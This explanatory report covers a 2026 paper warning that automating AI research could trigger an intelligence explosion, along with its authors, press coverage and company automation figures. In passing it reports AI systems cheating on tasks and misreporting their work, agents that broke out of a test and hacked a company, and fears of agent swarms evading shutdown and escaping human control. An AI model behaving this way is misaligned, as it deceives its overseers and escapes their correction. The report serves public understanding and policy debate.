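# The September 2026 warning by AI pioneers about an intelligence explosion

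## What did the warning say, and who made it?

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Alan Chan, Christoph Winter and 20 colleagues, is a paper about what could follow if artificial intelligence (AI) systems take over the research and development (R&D) that companies do to make new AI systems. The authors think progress could then speed up so much that years of advances arrive in months or less. They call this an intelligence explosion, and they want governments to prepare for one now because there may be little time to act after it starts. The 22 authors include three winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies working to automate this research.

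The paper came out on Monday 28 September 2026. The Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, a group at the University of Cambridge, published it, as Alina Maria Stan reported in *The window for action may close* (2026) for the technology site The Next Web. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a policy research organisation, posted a summary the same day, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, with a link to the Cambridge copy. The authors also posted the paper on arXiv, a server where scientists share work before journal review. The paper has about eight pages of main text, 92 references, a set of notes and a mathematical supplement. Public warnings about AI have often been short open letters, but readers can check this one's premises one at a time, including where the authors admit that they lack data.

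### The authors

The three Turing Award winners are Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Barto of the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Hinton also has a Nobel Prize. Journalists often call Hinton and Bengio "godfathers of AI" for their early work on neural networks, the technique behind nearly all current AI systems. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes Hinton as one of three godfathers, and Quiroz-Gutierrez's *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (2026) calls Bengio one too. The third is Yann LeCun, who is not among the authors. Barto helped found a different field, reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and he is not usually called a godfather. Enikos' *«Νονοί» της ΑΙ προειδοποιούν για ανεξέλεγκτη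 «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), in Greek, and Jucan's *„Nașii AI" sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie" periculoasă* (2026), in Romanian, therefore correctly refer to two godfathers.

Four of the scientists hold senior company posts. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz is Microsoft's chief scientific officer. Dawn Song is listed only under the University of California, Berkeley, but is also Meta's vice president of AI research, as Stan noted, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. The economist Anton Korinek lists both Anthropic and the University of Virginia as affiliations. According to Stan, all the authors wrote in a personal capacity. The paper therefore doesn't commit these companies to anything, although they are named on its first page.

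About half of the remaining authors are little known outside the field. Hilary Greaves is a philosopher at Oxford. Winter works on law and AI. Chan, Sam Manning, Samuel Hammond, Tom Davidson, Daniel Eth, Girish Sastry, Ben Bariach and Sören Mindermann work at universities, research institutes and policy organisations, mostly on how AI will affect society and what to do about it. Thore Graepel, Philip Torr, Sheila McIlraith and Jeff Clune are academic computer scientists.

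Several of the 22 authors also produced evidence that the paper relies on. Clark co-wrote the Anthropic report behind one of the paper's main figures on automation. Clune belonged to the team that built an automated research pipeline, which the paper offers as an early proof of concept. Davidson and Korinek co-wrote the economic model that Chan and colleagues use to argue that a few hard-to-automate tasks need not stop an explosion. The authors know the evidence firsthand, and some of it exists only inside the companies. But a reader who wants a second opinion on those points has to look beyond the author list, and for the company figures there is often no other source. The authors themselves complain of this, and their first request to governments is for better data.

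### The terms

The AI systems in question are built around models. A model is a very large set of numbers that together turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. In training, a computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers using huge amounts of data until the outputs improve. For the most capable models, a single training run can take three months or more. The developer can then run the trained model on actual requests, which is called inference. Running one copy costs far less than training, and the developer can run as many copies at once as its hardware allows.

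People in the field call that hardware compute. It consists of specialised chips in data centres, which companies use to train models, run them and test new ideas. Chips that are serving customers aren't available for testing new training methods, so a company with a million tireless artificial researchers would still have to find chips for their experiments.

An AI agent is a model that is given tools and a goal and works through many steps without a person approving each one. An agent working on AI research might write code, run it, read the error message, fix the fault, rerun the experiment and write up the result. Agents can also work in teams. When Chan and colleagues write about AI systems doing R&D, they mostly mean such agents rather than a chatbot that answers a researcher's questions.

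AI can improve through advances in hardware or software. Hardware advances bring more chips or better ones. Software advances improve everything else that goes into a model: the data, the algorithms, the code and the way a company organises its research. Examples are a method that trains an equally good model on half the chips and a better supply of synthetic data, which is training material that AI systems generate. New chips usually wait on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years, whereas a company can use an improved model for research almost at once. The authors therefore concentrate on a software-driven intelligence explosion, which needs no growth in the stock of chips. They add in their conclusion that hardware progress would make an explosion even more likely.

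"Recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion" are often used as synonyms, which causes much of the confusion about the warning. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which help to build the next ones. "Intelligence explosion" describes how fast AI improves. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) traces both ideas to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Ord points out that this implies a repeating process, in which a first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on. Such a process would not necessarily speed up as it repeated.

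Some invented numbers show why. Suppose each generation of AI is better than the last by the same amount, and the first takes 12 months to build the second. If each generation then needs half as long as the one before, the intervals run 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. Four generations arrive in under two years, and in theory any number of others could follow before the two years were up, though physical limits would break the pattern well before that. Now suppose the intervals run 12, 11, 10.5 and 10.25 months, with the reduction halving each time. This is still recursive self-improvement, since each generation helps build the next one faster, but there is no explosion because the interval never drops below ten months.

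*When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), finds no consensus among experts on whether progress would accelerate or level off, even if the use of AI in AI research keeps growing. A weak form of recursive self-improvement already exists. Ord lists AI systems that found better training algorithms, helped write the code for new AI systems and ran experiments to improve them, and calls these minor examples of partial automation.

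The definition of an explosion also does not include a threshold of intelligence. If a system surpassed every human expert after twenty years of steady progress, that would not count as an explosion.

### The argument

Chan and colleagues write that AI systems now produce most of the code inside the companies that build them and carry out a growing part of the research with little supervision. They acknowledge that these systems also disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misreport their own work, but they still expect AI research to be among the first kinds of work that AI takes over. This is because the research happens almost entirely on computers and has many clear measures of success, and because companies have a strong commercial motive to automate it and unrivalled records of how they do it themselves. Chan and colleagues expect much more automation within a few years, and they ask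 readers to take seriously the possibility of full automation in that time.

Automation could then start a feedback loop. As AI systems take on more of the research, they in effect add researchers to a company's workforce, and those researchers produce better AI systems, which expand the workforce again. The authors estimate that if systems reached expert level at today's running costs, one company's present chips could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. Technology has had feedback loops before, since better chips have long powered better tools for designing chips, but the authors think this one would differ because machines would do more of the work. When people still carry out most of the steps, faster machines speed up only the rest, so the loop gets stronger as the human share shrinks.

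The argument depends most on the third step, that the loop would outrun the things that slow it down, and the authors are least sure of this step. They discuss four kinds of friction. The first is diminishing returns, the tendency of new ideas to become harder to find. They think the evidence suggests that an explosion could still happen despite this, but they call the data limited and the models stylised. The second is the need for compute and data. They describe the evidence on compute as mixed, and for data the answer depends on the field. On tasks that resist automation, they have only indirect, theoretical support, and on processes that simply take time, such as long training runs, they say they lack direct evidence. They conclude that there is "a coherent pathway" to a software-driven explosion that is consistent with what is known. This is a modest claim, because a pathway can be consistent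 with the evidence without being likely, and the authors never put a probability on an explosion. They also say that productivity gains so far fall short of what would set one off, though newer systems are probably getting close.

The authors say an intelligence explosion could bring forward medical cures and other benefits by years or decades. It could also produce dangerous abilities faster than society can build defences, leave people unable to oversee or correct the systems they have made, and give one company or state such a lead that the usual checks on power stop working. In the most extreme case, they say, losing control could lead to the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. They also give reasons for doubt. AI might become superhuman in a few narrow fields long before it becomes superhuman in general, and even a generally superhuman system would have to wait for experiments,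 supply chains and regulators.

From this they conclude that governments should act ahead of time to get a view of what is happening inside the companies, develop ways to steer and slow the process, and prepare society for the effects. This advice requires only that an explosion be a real possibility, that the stakes be very high, and that institutions move more slowly than what they are supposed to govern. Someone who thinks an explosion improbable could therefore still accept most of it. A stronger objection would be that the possibility is negligible, or that preparing for it would not be worthwhile. The warning concedes part of the second objection, acknowledging that a government could abuse powers to slow research, for example by holding back every company except a favoured one, and that delay would also postpone the benefits.

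### The closing sentence and the press

The paper's argument ends with the line that most coverage quoted: "Once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close."

The sentence applies only if an explosion has begun, and "may" leaves open the possibility that people could still do something even then. The authors say in a note that defining an intelligence explosion precisely enough to recognise one is "tricky", and they leave it to future work. CSET goes further and warns that extreme scenarios may be hard either to detect or to rule out in advance. A government that took the sentence literally and waited for the explosion to begin would, at present, have no agreed way of telling that it had.

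Axios reported the paper quickly, at 15:00 UTC on 28 September, and its article contains the two clearest departures from the text. In *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (2026), Bradley Olson wrote that, according to the authors, models able to automate their own improvement "will create" an explosion. The authors wrote "could" in the abstract and "might" in the conclusion. Olson corrected this further down, describing an explosion as far from certain and listing the frictions, but a reader who stopped after the first few paragraphs would have thought the authors were predicting one.

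The other departure is in the title Axios gave the page for search results and sharing, "'Window for action may close' if AI begins improving itself, AI pioneers warn". It changes the condition, which matters more than the slip over "will". The authors say AI has already begun to improve AI, so if that were the trigger, the window might be closing today and much of their advice would come too late. In the paper the trigger is the explosion itself, which leaves a period of unknown length in which automation is rising and governments can still prepare. The recommendations are all written for that period. Olson's article quotes the sentence correctly at the end, so the title doesn't match the text beneath it.

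The Next Web's report, timestamped 8:45 pm on 28 September, follows the paper closely, keeping its "could" and its description of the automation forecasts as tentative. Enikos, a Greek news site, relayed the *Guardian*'s coverage that evening and translated the closing sentence accurately, but it explained recursive self-improvement as AI improving its own technology without human intervention. The term usually also covers systems that only help with the improvement. In the paper, the phrase appears only in the titles of cited works. The feedback loop Chan and colleagues describe strengthens gradually as AI takes over a larger share of the work, although their estimates of how fast progress could accelerate assume full automation.

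By the morning of 29 September the story had reached Romania and South Korea. The Korean report, 정 (2026), *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*, for the news site iNews24, gives the right number of authors and names the Cambridge programme, but is firmer about dates than the paper is. According to the report, the researchers judged that most AI research projects lasting several months could be automated within two years. The paper attributes a similar date, mid-2028, to "some tentative extrapolations" of recent trends. The report also includes Song's remark to the *Wall Street Journal* that overseeing the work of AI agents now requires AI because human ability alone is no longer enough.

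GovAI's own summary simplified the paper before the newspapers did. It keeps the "could" but changes "superhuman" systems to "superintelligent" ones, describes systems that "irreversibly" escape human control, and omits the paper's mention of extinction. The paper's abstract states, with no "could" or "might", that AI is "on track" to take over most of the work of AI research within a few years. This forecast about automation is the boldest in the paper, and it is also the part of the argument that outsiders can most readily compare with events.

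## Why did it come in September 2026?

The idea behind the warning is about 75 years old, but most of the evidence for it dates from 2026. Chan and colleagues take their figures on automation inside AI companies from documents that appeared between May and September, so they could not have written the same paper in 2025. The warning also reached a public that was already worried. In one week in early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's chief executive and a researcher who had just left Anthropic each warned about AI systems that improve themselves.

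### Turing and Good

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the theoretical groundwork for computers, gave a lecture in 1951 called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He expected that machines able to learn from experience would soon surpass human thinking and at some point take control. He said little about how this would happen, beyond suggesting that the machines could improve their thinking by talking to each other.

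I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on German codes during the Second World War, supplied the mechanism. Good's essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which Chan and colleagues date to 1966, contains an argument short enough to set out in full:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
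2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.

Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He thought people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good's premises support the claim that a machine better than people at everything could build an even better machine. The argument for an explosion also needs a premise about speed, and Chan and colleagues spend most of their evidence section on that. They assume less than Good did in one respect, because their loop could start with systems that are very good at AI research but unremarkable elsewhere.

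The idea also has a more dramatic version, which owes a good deal to science fiction and goes well beyond what Chan and colleagues claim. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Smith (2026) uses Vernor Vinge's novels to describe this version, in which AI becomes godlike almost instantly once it passes some threshold of ability.

### The warnings of 2023 and 2024

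Some of the same people had warned the public before. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, as it does pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. The signatories asked for no particular law, budget or institution, which is probably one reason so many people could agree to sign.

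Bengio, Hinton and colleagues made the detailed requests in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024). They released a draft in October 2023, and *Science* published the final version on 20 May 2024, the day before governments met in Seoul for an AI safety summit. Seven of its 25 authors also wrote the 2026 paper: Bengio, Hinton, Song, Clune, McIlraith, Torr and Mindermann.

They asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications dealt with safety. They wanted governments to set up expert bodies that could act fast, and to give outside auditors access to a model from the start of its development. Developers would have to make a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system keeps risks within acceptable limits. Safety cases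 are already used in aviation and for medical devices. Rules would tighten automatically when AI reached certain abilities and relax if progress slowed, and governments would have to be ready to license the most capable systems or halt their development. The University of Oxford's press release for the paper, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, compared the US AI Safety Institute's annual budget of $10 million with the Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion to show how far there was to go.

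Bengio and colleagues gave AI research by AI only one sentence in their 2024 paper, noting that progress in AI enables faster progress and citing the automation of programming, data collection and chip design. Clune went much further in the press release, saying that AI was already speeding up its own development dramatically and that a breakthrough in self-improving AI "could happen any month". So at least one of the seven was thinking about this in 2024, but the group did not build their case on it. The 2026 paper is entirely about it. Both papers end their account of lost control with the same worst outcome, in almost identical words: "the marginalization or extinction of humanity".

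The author list changed too. In 2024 no author listed an AI company as an affiliation, although some had ties to the industry. For example, Clune advised Google DeepMind, and Anca Dragan joined it after finishing the manuscript. The 2026 paper lists Pachocki at OpenAI, Clark at Anthropic and Horvitz at Microsoft. Company leaders had signed the 2023 statement, but it was one sentence long and committed them to very little. These three helped write a paper that recommends considering compulsory reporting and outside audits for companies like their employers.

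New evidence had also come from the AI companies themselves. Bengio and colleagues relied on estimates that outsiders could make, such as that investment in training the best models was tripling every year. Outsiders could not estimate how much of a company's research its own AI systems were doing, but by September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both published figures on this. Chan and colleagues open their argument with those figures.

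### From a forecast to a call to slow down

Both companies had been discussing the subject in public for some months. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that recursive self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers did not share what they knew about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). In early May 2026, Clark gave a better than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, a forecast about automation rather than an intelligence explosion, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported.

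On 4 June Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro set out the case at length in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. They released internal data and described three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls, perhaps because good research judgement can't come from more chips and data, or because energy and chips run short. They thought this unlikely. In the second, AI does most of the development work while people still choose the directions and judge the results. They believed Anthropic was probably heading there. In the third, AI systems design and build their own successors, and the pace depends on compute. They were least certain whether such systems would stay under control, since small faults in one model could grow as it built the next.

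Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing the most advanced AI development, and Scientific American led its report with this. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but Favaro and Clark thought a company that stopped alone would mostly change who was in front. They admitted that compliance would be hard to check, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. The essay is a direct forerunner of the September paper. Clark co-wrote both, and Korinek, another of the paper's 22 authors, gave feedback on the essay's draft.

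Researchers had worried for years, but public alarm rose sharply after July, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report of 29 September in The Jerusalem Post.

On 6 September OpenAI published *An Alien Mind*, an essay by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki recalls a night in mid-2023 when early results on reasoning models, which work through a problem in words before answering, persuaded him that machines would become meaningfully smarter than people within his lifetime. He and a colleague spent that night wondering how to alert people. Three years later he wrote that, based on internal results, he strongly expected the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He did not say what the results were,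 so readers cannot check the claim.

Pachocki wrote that OpenAI was steering its research towards recursive self-improvement because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier, but he did not think researchers collectively should greatly accelerate the field. He wrote that no developer had solved alignment (getting AI to try to do the right thing by human standards) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped companies would slow down voluntarily until there were shared safety standards, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. His strongest argument for continuing to build smarter models quickly was that people would need them for defence against other AI. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI published a second post at about the same time, with figures on how much of its research work AI agents now handled.

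Two days later, it became public that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, had resigned. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), the *Wall Street Journal* reported on 8 September that he was leaving the industry and thought things could be out of control by the end of 2027. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) added the next day that, in Coxon's view, Anthropic was racing to reach superintelligence first because it believed it was the only responsible developer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon's claim that many researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI believe AI could wipe out humanity. Hubinger put the risk of this within the next decade at more than 10%, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree* (Ma, 2026).

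Coxon's former boss, Amodei (2026), followed on Saturday 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on the industry to improve AI models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He added that "progress will still seem fast". He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly, in Ma's summary, because it could upgrade itself. He also worried that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

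Coxon gave a similar time frame on NBC's *Meet the Press* the next day, saying he expected AI's abilities to be "quite scary" in six months to a year. He said a kill switch would probably still work on many systems but might fail against a swarm that was hacking its way across the internet. The agreement on timing is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Coxon had worked at Amodei's company until days before and referred to Amodei's essay in the interview.

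Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei about slowing down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised a different objection, asking why Amodei should set the pace even if AI did need pacing. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. The 2026 paper has authors from the same companies, so a reader might have the same suspicion about it. The suspicion applies less to the paper than to Amodei's essay, because most of the paper's authors don't work for AI companies and because it calls for governments to obtain the data and consider the rules.

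Amodei's essay came out only 16 days before the paper, and 22 people are unlikely to have written a paper with a mathematical supplement in that time, so the September warnings probably did not prompt it. But the paper cites Pachocki's essay and new figures from Anthropic and OpenAI, so its authors were still updating it that month.

OpenAI and Anthropic meanwhile both launched new models in September, according to The Jerusalem Post, although OpenAI said on the day the paper came out that it was holding back a more powerful one. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said the companies' idea of pacing amounted to "don't speed up a lot" and accused them of exaggerating how much the problem was one of coordination. His criticism goes against the condition Favaro and Clark set in June, that Anthropic would wait for others to slow down as well.

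Hinton gave his explanation for the timing in a post on X on 3 October. In *"AI教父"Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a Chinese report on the paper, 董 paraphrases him as saying that the idea of an intelligence explosion through recursive self-improvement is old, but that many frontier researchers have only recently come to believe it could happen soon. Clark, Pachocki and Amodei had all publicly moved closer to that view since May. But in September the writer Ramez Naam argued in a guest post on Smith's blog that no explosion was imminent. By late November Smith was complaining that almost every discussion of AI safety he came across in San Francisco focused on whether one was imminent.

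## How much AI research does AI already do?

AI writes most of the code at the companies that build it and, at Anthropic, leads about a quarter of the research and development work. People still choose the problems and judge the results, and they often step in when a task takes several hours. Chan and colleagues expect AI to take over most of this work within a few years, largely because the companies' own figures have changed so fast. But each company measured something different, and most of the figures concern carrying out research rather than deciding what to research.

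### Anthropic's code and its automation index

Before February 2025, Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's code. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%. Anthropic counted lines that engineers had added to the company's working code after approval. The 80% figure is probably an underestimate, because the tracking system misses some of Claude's lines and the lines not credited to Claude include code that ordinary software generates automatically. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code.

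The number is probably accurate, but writing code is only part of research. Claude's share of the code can be 100% even when a scientist came up with the experiment alone.

Anthropic tried to measure the research work more directly in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September. Chan and colleagues took their second figure from this paper, which reports that the share of R&D work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

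The scale behind this figure comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI had divided the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. It called this a "first version" and expected others to correct it. In a summary by the website Envisioning, AI adds nothing to the task at level 0, and further up the scale it first assists with the task and then collaborates on it. At level 4 AI leads, doing most of the work while a person gives a high-level instruction and supervises. At level 5 AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

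Suppose a team wants to know whether a new way of filtering training data produces a better model. AI assists if it explains an error message to the researcher writing the filter. It collaborates if it and the researcher write and debug the filter together. It leads if the researcher asks for a comparison of the old and new filters and gets back a finished experiment to check. At level 5, hardly anyone would need to request the experiment or check the results.

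IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic applied the scale. The company collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 entries, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. Claude then investigated how each kind of task was done and how much of it AI did, and a separate Claude model assigned its level on the scale. In August, AI led about 26% of the work and at least collaborated on more than 90%, but did none of the measured work fully autonomously. IT之家 reports a starting point of under 1% in February, which is consistent with the 1% that Chan and colleagues report for March.

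Part of the rise from 1% to 26% in five months may come from the way the scale works rather than from a sudden jump in ability. If many tasks were already close to the line between "collaborates" and "leads" in the spring, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved them across it at about the same time. But level 5, the next level, could stay at 0% for a long time even while Claude improves steadily.

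Sampling in July may also have raised the figure. By then Anthropic's staff were taking on work because Claude could do it. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Work like this increases AI's share of the total even though AI hasn't taken it over from human researchers.

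The other obvious weakness is that Claude is grading Claude. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with about the same access as its internal risk teams, to monitor figures such as these. The company treats the step from "collaborates" to "leads" as a risk in its own right. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) explains that AI that leads may start to make consequential decisions, including about the direction of the research.

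### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI published its own measurements on 6 September, the same day as Pachocki's essay. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by that month. OpenAI uses the term for a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

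Most of OpenAI's figures measure how heavily its researchers use agents. For every eight-hour day a person in the research organisation works, agents now run for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days. Before June 2026, agents ran for less time in total than people worked. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000.

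These figures measure effort, so an agent that runs for eight hours counts as one agent-workday whether or not it solves the problem. The dollar figure is even harder to interpret. In the programmer Simon Willison's description of OpenAI's chart, daily spending per researcher stayed at around $150 into July, then rose steeply to about $600 by late August. Willison (2026) guesses that staff had just gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If that model costs more to run, some of the rise would reflect its price.

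OpenAI also used an AI classifier to check whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, including on longer tasks. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI concludes that agents still require "significant human steering", and more of it as tasks get more complex.

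OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's categories. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January and has grown since, as have technical help and the monitoring of training runs. High-level planning remains a minimal fraction of the output. That is weaker evidence of human control than it seems, because OpenAI measured output in tokens, the chunks of text a model produces, and deciding what to work on takes far fewer tokens than writing a program. Separately, OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

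OpenAI's most persuasive indicator of automation may be that researchers are asking colleagues for help less often, since they didn't do this to produce a good automation score. Several teams have held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance has fallen in 2026, and one team has stopped holding the sessions. Posts in a main internal channel for technical support have also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has picked up the traffic.

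Chan and colleagues also quote statements by OpenAI and Google from a May 2026 report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI said that AI assists in practically all parts of the company and that agents help train, evaluate and secure future models. Google said its staff use AI in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task". Neither company gave figures, and both statements would be true even if AI only assisted staff.

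Google has since given more specific figures. In October, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This implies that AI handled roughly one change in eight without help. Google counted code changes, while Anthropic's 26% covers all kinds of R&D work, so the two figures don't show that Google is behind.

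### The extrapolation to 2028

For their forecast, Chan and colleagues use a measure with a longer history, METR's time horizon. This is the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given success rate, measured by how long a human expert needs rather than how long the system takes. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

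METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). People with relevant expertise first did the tasks against the clock. The AI systems then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and METR fitted a curve that predicts a system's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write such a curve is

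$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* says how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives horizons at 80% success too, and these are necessarily shorter. If *b* were 1, for example, the 80% horizon would be a quarter of the 50% one.

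The best model in the 2025 paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and METR already suspected that the pace had picked up in 2024. Chan and colleagues put the doubling time since 2024 at about three months. They calculate that if that pace holds, AI will be able to complete tasks that take an expert several months by mid-2028. Many AI research projects take no longer than that.

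METR updated its measurements on 20 November, after the warning, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

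If the horizon is one week on 20 November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it would double about 5.4 times in the 19.3 months to 1 July 2028. It would then be about 41 weeks, or nine and a half months of full-time work. The table gives the same calculation for other doubling times, and the date on which the horizon would reach 13 weeks, or three months.

| Time per doubling | Horizon on 1 July 2028 | Horizon reaches three months |
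|---|---|---|
| 3 months (Chan and colleagues, since 2024) | about 20 months | October 2027 |
| 3.6 months (latest figure) | about 9½ months | end of 2027 |
| 7 months (trend from 2019) | about 1½ months | January 2029 |

The mid-2028 date doesn't depend on the fastest estimate. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach three-month tasks about half a year before then, and even a return to the old, slow trend would delay them only until early 2029.

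The starting value is less certain than it looks in the table. In early 2026 METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026) pointed out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is about 12 times the bottom, a gap of 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the latest pace. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the test had few very long tasks and that METR had often guessed how long they would take people. METR has since added much longer tasks, but it has estimated the human times for these too. The full title of the November report includes the warning that the relevant abilities "are getting harder to measure".

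Errors of this kind could go either way, but recent forecasts have been too cautious. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a horizon of 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. The horizon reported in November was a 40-hour working week.

A company would be unlikely to give AI a three-month project with only a 50% chance of success. Anthropic notes that the trend looks the same at 80% reliability, so requiring more reliability delays the date by a fixed amount without slowing the trend. If the more reliable tasks are a quarter as long, as in the example above, the delay would be two doublings, or about seven months.

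The larger assumption is that a months-long research project resembles a very long version of METR's tasks. Those are software tasks with a defined goal and a result that someone can score. Research projects often have neither. The question may change halfway, and people may disagree for a year about whether the answer is any good. OpenAI's data already show a gap of this sort. The best models succeed without help about half the time on METR tasks that represent a week's work, while most successful tasks of four to eight hours inside OpenAI involved a human intervention. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's figure covers six months and includes older models, and a researcher might step in to save time when the agent would have succeeded eventually. Still, the extrapolation is better evidence about well-specified projects lasting several months than about research in general.

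### Can AI come up with the research?

In one of the successes that Chan and colleagues cite, Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

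Chan and colleagues also write that AI can sometimes predict which next research step is worth taking better than people can. The claim is based on an Anthropic test that used 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher had gone off course. Claude models were given only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which was also given the rest of the session, compared each proposal with the human's choice. It rated the proposal better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview, the best of April 2026.

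Anthropic picked those moments because the human had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move was strong, the models beat it only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is evidence of improvement, but replacing the researchers with Claude would lose most of their good decisions.

Another example is the automated pipeline that Clune helped to build, which came up with ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper. The paper passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, though Chan and colleagues acknowledge that workshops can have somewhat laxer standards than the main conference.

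These successes are less useful if AI misreports its results, which Chan and colleagues acknowledge it sometimes does. A company can still use a researcher, human or artificial, who fails nine times out of ten, provided it can tell which attempt succeeded. If the reports are unreliable, somebody has to check the results again, and the company still needs the supervision that automation was supposed to save.

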